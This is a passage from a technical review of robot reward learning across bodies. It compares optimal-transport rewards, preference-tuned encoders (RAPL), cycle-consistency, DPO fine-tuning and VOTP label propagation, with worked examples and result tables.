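| Transport on latents alone | 33% | 17% |
| No alignment | 22% | 0% |
| Transport guided by frame-by-frame movement | 14% | 17% |

The method in the last row differs from the one in the first only in comparing movements at equal times. Humans can move two or three times as fast as a remotely controlled robot, so this pairs movements poorly, and on familiar drawers it did worse than no alignment. The gains on new drawers are less certain than they look from the percentages, because each method had only 12 trials there, two per drawer. The full method succeeded in four and plain transport in two.

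Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEgo*, found the opposite at a much larger scale. They trained on about 2,659 hours of human and robot data and applied a transport loss only to the roughly 20 hours in which people and robots performed the same tasks. They then trained further on robot data and tested seven tasks on a real two-armed robot. The model trained with the transport loss succeeded in 49 of 140 trials, and the model without it succeeded in 61.

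Most of the difference came from trials with a change such as a rotated pot, a heavier cup or dimmer light. With the transport loss, successes fell from 30 to 22 out of 70 in those trials, and from 31 to 27 in the normal setting. If all trials were independent and the two models equally good, an overall gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the loss failed to help than that it does harm.

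Differences between the two methods may explain the disagreement. Punamiya and colleagues trained on one task at a time and warned that similar movements may be a less useful guide when a model learns many tasks. For example, reaching for a cup can look much like reaching for a button. Wu and colleagues' published cost also multiplies the distance between two latents by a weight based on how well their movements correspond. If a larger weight means a better correspondence, a good pair has a higher cost than a bad one at the same distance, whereas Punamiya and colleagues lower the cost of good pairs.

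Neither result directly tests a transport reward. Wu and colleagues aligned the latents that produce actions, where a policy has a reason to represent the two bodies differently. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) explains that if a network gives a human view and a robot view the same code whenever the object is in the same position, a shared decoder has to produce the same action for both. This fails when the two bodies need different movements. Wu and colleagues partly allowed for this by using separate outputs for human and robot actions.

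An encoder used only for a reward does not have to choose actions, so it can safely give a hand and a gripper the same vector when the object is in the same position. It must still give different vectors to different object positions. Wu and colleagues' comparison of three other training methods shows the risk of considering only how similar the latents are across bodies. The model with the most similar latents for human and robot videos of the same task was also the worst at separating different tasks, and succeeded in 44 per cent of robot trials. Another model had slightly less similar latents but separated the tasks much better, and succeeded in 54 per cent.

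## Choosing the features with human preferences

Object trackers and masks require someone to specify which objects or regions are relevant. Representation-Aligned Preference-Based Learning (RAPL), which Tian and colleagues propose, instead learns what is relevant from a person's comparisons of videos. The person doesn't have to name any features, and the videos don't need recorded actions. RAPL uses the comparisons to change the encoder, then computes an ordinary transport reward from the new embeddings.

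### From a ranking to a distance

Suppose a robot pushes both objects into the goal region together in video A. In video B it pushes them together but stops halfway, and in video C it pushes only one of them. A person who wants the objects to move together ranks the videos A, B, C from best to worst. RAPL uses the best video as an anchor and takes the ranking to mean that B is more similar to A than C is, in the ways that matter to this person.

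The transport cost d(A, B) between the embeddings of A and B should therefore be lower than d(A, C). RAPL turns the two costs into a probability for the ranking:

P = exp(−d(A, B)) / (exp(−d(A, B)) + exp(−d(A, C))).

This is a Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the probability of winning a comparison. If the encoder gives transport costs d(A, B) = 0.5 and d(A, C) = 0.3, the person's ranking has a probability of 0.45. Training changes the encoder to make all the collected rankings more probable. If the costs become 0.1 and 0.9, the probability rises to 0.69. With cosine distances, no transport cost exceeds 2, so the probability never exceeds 0.88, and training keeps pushing apart videos that are already in the right order.

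A ranking by quality is not always a ranking by similarity. Suppose a person cares equally about progress and about keeping the objects together, and each video has a score from 0 to 1 for both:

| Video | Progress | Together | Total | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 |

The person ranks B above C, but C is closer to A when the distance includes both scores. RAPL would still train the encoder to place B closer to A. Rankings therefore push the encoder towards a single measure of overall quality, not necessarily towards the separate features behind it.

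RAPL trains only the last layer of the encoder. In ResNet-18, this layer turns 512 numbers per image into the 32 numbers of the embedding, so training adjusts about 16,000 weights. Because the layer is linear, it can strengthen, weaken or combine the 512 numbers, but it can't recover information they don't contain.

Strengthening a feature can be enough to correct which robot earns more reward. In the earlier block example, the robot that left the block behind earned more than the one that delivered it. If the layer divides the two arm numbers by ten and multiplies the block's number by ten, the first robot's distance from the expert becomes 0.90 and the second's becomes 0.0005, so the robot that delivered the block now earns more.

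After this training, the encoder stays frozen. The transport reward still requires ten expert videos, so RAPL needs demonstrations as well as rankings.

### Why progress is not enough

Earlier methods trained encoders without asking people which features mattered. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) used temporal cycle-consistency, as Dadashi and colleagues did for their door-opening hand. This method matches frame t of one video to a second video by averaging the second video's embeddings, with more weight on those closer to frame t's embedding. It then matches that average back to the first video with the same kind of weighting, which gives an average frame number μ. The loss is (μ − t)², so if t is 20 and μ is 26, the loss is 36.

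The loss is low only when frames from the same stage of a task have similar embeddings in every video and frames from different stages have different embeddings. The encoder therefore learns to measure progress. The XIRL reward is the negative squared distance between the current frame's embedding and the average embedding of the demonstrations' last frames, divided by a constant.

To test whether this works across bodies, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, a flat simulated world in which an agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a pink zone. The agent is a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two arms. The long stick can sweep all three pieces at once, and its demonstrations are less than half as long as the gripper's. When they trained the encoder on three bodies and used its reward for the fourth, the new agent learned better than it did with the other learned rewards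 they tried. In some cases it learned faster than with the benchmark's own reward.

Progress is the wrong measure when a person also cares how the robot gets to the goal. In the demonstrations for the two-object task, both objects advance together, so their average position is enough to identify the stage of the task. Cycle-consistency then gives the encoder no reason to record the two positions separately. Suppose it records only the average:

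| Frame | Expert's objects | Robot's objects | Average in both videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The robot pushes one object to the goal before touching the other, but its transport cost is zero. With straight-line distances between the separate positions, the cost would be 0.28. Comparing whole videos doesn't help if the encoder has discarded the difference between their middle frames. Tian and colleagues similarly explain why a cycle-consistency encoder failed in their experiments. They say that pushing one object alone makes the image look more like the goal, so the reward goes up.

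The first tests of RAPL used two modified X-MAGICAL tasks. In one, the agent had to keep itself and the object out of a forbidden zone on the way to the goal. In the other, it had to push two objects together. RAPL learned from 150 ranked triplets, and the cycle-consistency encoder from 500 demonstrations. RAPL's policies succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts at the first task and about 60 per cent at the second, roughly the same as policies trained on the true reward. The cycle-consistency reward stayed high even when the agent approached the goal in a way the user disliked.

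When Tian and colleagues removed the preference for keeping the objects together, so that only progress mattered, the two methods reached similar success rates. This suggests that cycle-consistency can guide a policy, and that its weakness in the other tests comes from what it measures.

### Changing only the encoder

The main experiment used the two-object task with a simulated Franka arm. Tian and colleagues changed only the encoder, keeping the transport reward and the learning algorithm the same. They compared RAPL with an ImageNet encoder, R3M, the masked autoencoder MVP, a version of MVP tuned on images of the task, and a cycle-consistency encoder trained on 500 demonstrations. RAPL reached a success rate of about 70 per cent, close to the result with the true reward. None of the other encoders got much above 10 per cent in the same number of training rounds.

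Tian and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true reward over 100 videos. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rewards put the frames in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The table includes direct reward prediction, which trains a network on the rankings to output a reward for each image, without using transport.

| Reward | Franka, two objects | Franka, cluttered table | Kuka, two objects |
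|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Transport, tuned MVP | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Transport, R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Transport, ImageNet | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Transport, MVP | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Most of the encoders without preference training gave rewards almost unrelated to the true reward. The low scores for R3M and MVP agree with the comparison of 14 encoders, in which R3M and another masked autoencoder did worst. Tuning MVP on pictures of the task helped a little, so familiarity with the scene explains only a small part of RAPL's lead.

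A correlation of 0.59 is not especially high for a reward that trained policies as well as the true one did. But such correlations can be a poor guide to how well a reward trains policies, as Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) found in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*. They measured how well each reward's ranking of whole videos correlated with the true ranking on X-MAGICAL, and a reward with a correlation of 0.52 trained a much better policy than two rewards with correlations of 0.61. A reward can agree with the true one almost everywhere and still be wrong in the few situations that decide whether the robot succeeds. The policy results are therefore stronger evidence for RAPL than the correlations.

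### A cluttered table and another arm

The cluttered task had two rectangular blocks and four cubes on the table, in red, green and the same blue as the goal region. The user wanted the robot to push the two rectangular blocks to the goal together, whatever their colour, and to leave the cubes where they were. The arm also had to learn to grasp one block and use it to push the other, because its fingers alone could not push a block steadily.

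RAPL succeeded in about 65 per cent of attempts, again close to the success rate with the true reward, while the alternatives succeeded in around 10 per cent or fewer. Training on the rankings had made the encoder respond to shape more than colour. This task is a harder test of feature selection than the first, but the distractors were part of the same simulated scene throughout. Tian and colleagues did not change the lighting, camera or background between the expert videos and the rollouts.

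In another test, they trained the encoder on rankings of Franka videos and used it to reward a Kuka arm. RAPL again did about as well as the true reward, while the other learned rewards rarely led to success. In the earlier example with an arm and an object, RAPL's result corresponds to a small w, the weight of the arm in the distance. Every ranked video showed the same Franka, so the arm's appearance could not explain why one video was better than another.

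RAPL's correlation with the true reward fell from 0.59 to 0.47 on the Kuka, so the new arm still affected the distances. Switching between two mechanical arms that push objects across the same table is also a smaller change than switching from a human hand to a gripper.

In a second example, from X-MAGICAL, a medium stick learned to push two objects together using rewards from an encoder trained on videos of the short stick. Success rose from about 60 to about 80 per cent. A longer stick can keep the objects together more easily, but the medium stick would have had little chance to use this advantage if the reward had mainly favoured copying the short stick's movements.

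### What the comparison isolates

The other encoders in the Franka experiment used the same ten expert videos for computing the reward, but had no preference data to indicate which differences between videos mattered. Their failure shows that the transport reward needs suitable features, but not that preferences are the only way to get them. Haldar and colleagues trained an encoder by behaviour cloning on the demonstrations, and it made transport rewards work on real robots. Tian and colleagues did not include an encoder of that kind. Unlike RAPL, it would have needed the expert's actions.

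Direct reward prediction used the same 150 triplets as RAPL, started from the same ResNet-18 and also changed only the last layer of the encoder. It was competitive on X-MAGICAL but failed on the Franka task. After 350 rounds of training, the policy was earning a high predicted reward while its true success rate was still near zero, which shows that the predicted reward was at fault rather than the learning algorithm.

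The rankings alone therefore don't explain RAPL's success, since how they enter the reward matters too. But the comparison also changes whether the reward uses demonstrations. RAPL computes its reward from ten expert videos, whereas direct prediction scores each image on its own. The videos show the task done well, so RAPL's encoder only has to learn from the rankings what to compare. With direct prediction, the network has to learn the whole task from 150 triplets.

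Three further tests could distinguish between these explanations. The first would use the direct predictor's encoder in a transport reward. The second would keep RAPL's encoder but replace the transport plan with a simpler matching rule, such as comparing frames at equal times. The third would give the direct predictor the ten expert videos as extra examples of preferred behaviour. Without these tests, the evidence supports using preferences, demonstrations and transport together, but is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

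Tian and colleagues looked for the cause in heat maps, which show where in an image the last layer's outputs are large. Direct prediction with 150 triplets responded to the arm and the background. With 300, it responded slightly more to the objects but still strongly to the arm. RAPL responded mainly to the objects, the point of contact and the goal region. The maps fit the explanation that direct prediction had learned from accidental differences between the videos. But a bright area shows only that this part of the image contributes a lot to the embedding. The goal region looks much the same in every frame, so it can be bright without helping to tell good frames from bad ones.

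Doubling the number of triplets improved the directly predicted reward's policy somewhat, though it still did clearly worse than RAPL. RAPL needed fewer rankings:

| Ranked triplets | RAPL's success on the Franka task |
|---|---|
| 150 | about 70% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 25 | about 45% |

Even 25 triplets gave a much better result than direct prediction did with 150. The first 25 rankings seem to produce most of the improvement, and the next 125 add only small refinements.

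Experiments by Mattson and colleagues suggest that triplets alone do not explain why RAPL works. They trained an encoder on ranked triplets of X-MAGICAL videos from several bodies, including failed attempts. They used straight-line distances instead of transport, and their reward was the distance to an average goal embedding. The resulting policies did poorly, even though training used about 128,000 triplets. Predicting the reward directly worked much better, with 5,000 comparisons of two videos.

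This experiment used different data, a different distance and a different reward from RAPL, so it was not a replication. Mattson and colleagues suggest the mixed-quality videos or the missing transport distance as possible causes. Their result shows that direct prediction can work with enough labels. Ranking three videos gives three pairwise comparisons, so 150 triplets amount to 450 comparisons, less than a tenth of the number their direct predictor used.

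The rankings in all these simulated tests came from a program that knew the true reward, so they had none of the errors or inconsistencies of human rankings. Tian and colleagues also chose the pool of videos to spread their true rewards roughly evenly. A user with a new robot can't do this, because measuring the spread requires the reward that the method is meant to find. If nearly all early attempts fail in similar ways, most triplets will contain little information about success.

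The policies received the true positions of the robot and the objects, and only the reward came from images. This makes the comparison between encoders cleaner than in studies where the encoder also feeds the policy, because poor policy input can't explain a failure. It also makes the task easier than for a real robot, which has to find the objects in its camera images before it can push them.

### Real users and pretrained policies

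Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested RAPL with a real person's rankings and a real Franka arm in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*. They chose three tasks in which a robot can succeed in a way the user dislikes. The robot had to pick up a cup by its handle without touching the inside, a bag of chips by its edge without crushing the contents, and a fork by its handle, which it then had to place gently in a bowl.

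For each task, Tian and colleagues first trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations. A diffusion policy produces a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The demonstrations covered several ways of doing the task, including ways that the user disliked, so the preferences only had to shift the policy towards behaviour it could already produce.

The transport reward enters this process as a source of labels. The steps are:

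1. The pretrained policy attempts the task from many starting arrangements, and cameras record the attempts.
2. The user ranks 20 sets of these videos, and RAPL tunes the encoder on the rankings.
3. The program adds up the transport reward over each recorded attempt and prefers the attempt with the higher total. It produces 200 artificial rankings in this way.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes the policy to make the preferred actions more likely than the rejected ones.

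For a preferred action sequence a⁺ and a rejected one a⁻ from the same starting image o, DPO in its standard form raises the probability

σ(α [log(π(a⁺|o) / π₀(a⁺|o)) − log(π(a⁻|o) / π₀(a⁻|o))]).

Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the original policy, α sets the strength of the preference and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If π makes a⁺ twice as likely as π₀ did and a⁻ half as likely, the bracketed term is log 4, and with α = 1 the probability is 0.8.

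DPO trains the policy without reinforcement learning and doesn't use the individual frame rewards directly. They sum to minus the transport cost, so the preference label depends only on which of the two attempts has the lower cost. This avoids several problems from earlier sections. The label stays the same if the transport plan attributes a failure to the wrong frame without changing the total cost, or if a fixed background adds the same amount to both costs. But DPO treats a pair with costs of 0.21 and 0.22 the same as a pair with costs of 0.1 and 0.9, so pairs with nearly equal costs can introduce wrong labels at full weight.

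To evaluate each policy, the user judged its behaviour as good or bad in 15 random arrangements per task. The robot sampled 100 motion plans, grouped them into four types and carried out the most likely one. The table shows the share of good behaviour:

| Source of the rankings for DPO | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
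| RAPL, from 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct prediction, from 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct prediction, from 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Transport, cycle-consistency encoder | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Transport, MVP | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Transport, R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

RAPL's average over the three tasks is 0.67, the same as with 100 rankings made by hand. The claim that RAPL needs one-fifth as much human preference data is based on this result. The saving matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day, according to Tian and colleagues. RAPL saves more of the user's time than the robot's, because the robot still has to carry out the attempts that the program compares.

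The factor of five compares only two amounts of data, 20 rankings and 100. Tian and colleagues did not report how well the policy does when DPO trains it directly on the 20 real rankings, or on 50 hand-labelled ones. If 50 were enough to reach 0.67, the factor would be two and a half. RAPL's policy also trained on more rankings, 200 artificial ones compared with 100 labelled by hand.

With 45 trials per method, RAPL's improvement over the original policy, from 0.27 to 0.67, is too large to attribute to chance. Its lead over direct prediction from 60 rankings, which averaged 0.50, is less certain. The scores may exaggerate how much the policies changed, because the robot always carries out the most likely type of motion. A small shift in probability that makes grasping the handle more likely than grasping the rim changes the judgement from bad to good.

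The experiment removes one serious doubt about the simulations by showing that a person's actual rankings were enough to tune the encoder. It leaves open whether a robot can learn a new task from scratch on real hardware with RAPL's reward. Reinforcement learning would search for behaviour that scores well, which could expose mistakes in the reward that never appeared in the pretrained policy's attempts.

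### Spreading a few labels instead

Another way to use a small number of preferences is to keep the encoder fixed and create more labels. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this with VOTP, the method they propose in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Its encoder is S3D, a network trained on a large collection of videos of everyday human activities. S3D turns a whole clip into one vector, so the vector can reflect movement as well as appearance. VOTP then uses optimal transport to match clips to clips, whereas RAPL matches frames to frames.

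A person first compares a few pairs of clips. VOTP then takes a new pair and computes a transport plan between its two clips and all the labelled ones. Suppose there is only one labelled pair, and the plan is:

| Plan | New clip A | New clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Worse labelled clip | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Better labelled clip | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Clip B matches the better clip in the labelled pair, and clip A matches the worse one. VOTP multiplies the weights that support this matching and subtracts the product of the weights for the opposite matching, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. The largest possible value is 0.25, so the normalised score is 0.6 in favour of B. With more labelled pairs, VOTP adds up their contributions. It discards new pairs whose score is below a threshold, set between 0.35 and 0.45 in the Meta-World tests. This removes the nearly tied pairs that RAPL passes on to DPO.

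VOTP uses the resulting labels to train an ordinary reward network with a Bradley–Terry model. The network assigns rewards to a fixed set of recorded attempts, and an offline algorithm learns the policy from them. VOTP thus predicts rewards directly, an approach that failed in RAPL's Franka test, but it trains the network on many more labels. In Meta-World, the average success rate over four tasks was 67.6 per cent with 10 labelled pairs and 50,000 unlabelled ones. It was 31.0 per cent with the 10 labelled pairs alone, and 80.1 per cent when every pair was given its correct label.

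The artificial labels agreed with the true reward in 93 to 97 per cent of cases on three of these tasks, but in only 67 per cent on the fourth, sweeping a puck into a hole. A frozen encoder can help extend a preference to other clips only if its distances reflect the difference the preference is based on. If S3D gives nearly the same vector to clips of objects moving together and clips of objects moving one at a time, extra clips will not help. Luu and colleagues mostly used labels based on the task's standard reward, so they did not test preferences of this kind.

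VOTP should be less sensitive to backgrounds than a transport reward is, because it uses only the transport plan. A background that adds the same amount to all of a clip's transport costs changes the reward but not the plan.

Luu and colleagues tested this by keeping the labelled clips clean and changing the scene in the unlabelled ones:

| Scene in the unlabelled clips | Opening a door | Opening a drawer | Average |
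|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84.0% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| Light moved | 88.8% | 74.4% | 81.6% |
| Light brighter or softer | 79.2% | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| New table and floor textures | 76.8% | 72.0% | 74.4% |
| Video background, easy | 79.2% | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| Video background, hard | 80.4% | 68.8% | 74.6% |

The average success rate never fell by more than 4 percentage points, and it often varied by more than that between training runs. ROT and similar methods lost much more when backgrounds changed, but this test was easier. The reward network and the policy received the true state, so the altered images could affect only the labels. The offline algorithm also made success less dependent on the labels, since with a reward of zero everywhere it still opened the door in 59.6 per cent of attempts and the drawer in 61.0 per cent. VOTP added about 17 points to this in the unchanged scene, and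 the worst distractor removed about a quarter of that gain.

Replacing the programmed labels with labels from four volunteers who were not roboticists changed the results on the four Meta-World tasks by at most 2 percentage points. On one of three simulated walking datasets, human labels lowered the score from 108 to 91.

Luu and colleagues then trained a real Sawyer arm from 40 to 50 recorded attempts per task, about half of them successful. A person compared 5 pairs of clips for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer, and VOTP labelled another 2,000 and 3,000 pairs. The policies used camera images, and each had ten trials per task:

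| Method | Lifting a banana | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20% | 40% |
| Human labels only | 50% | 50% |
| VOTP | 80% | 70% |

VOTP succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 for the human labels alone. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. The reward curves add some support. In a failed attempt to lift the banana, the network trained on five human labels gave high rewards, while the one trained on VOTP's labels kept its rewards low. The robot tests did not include changed backgrounds, so the evidence that VOTP tolerates distractors comes only from simulation.
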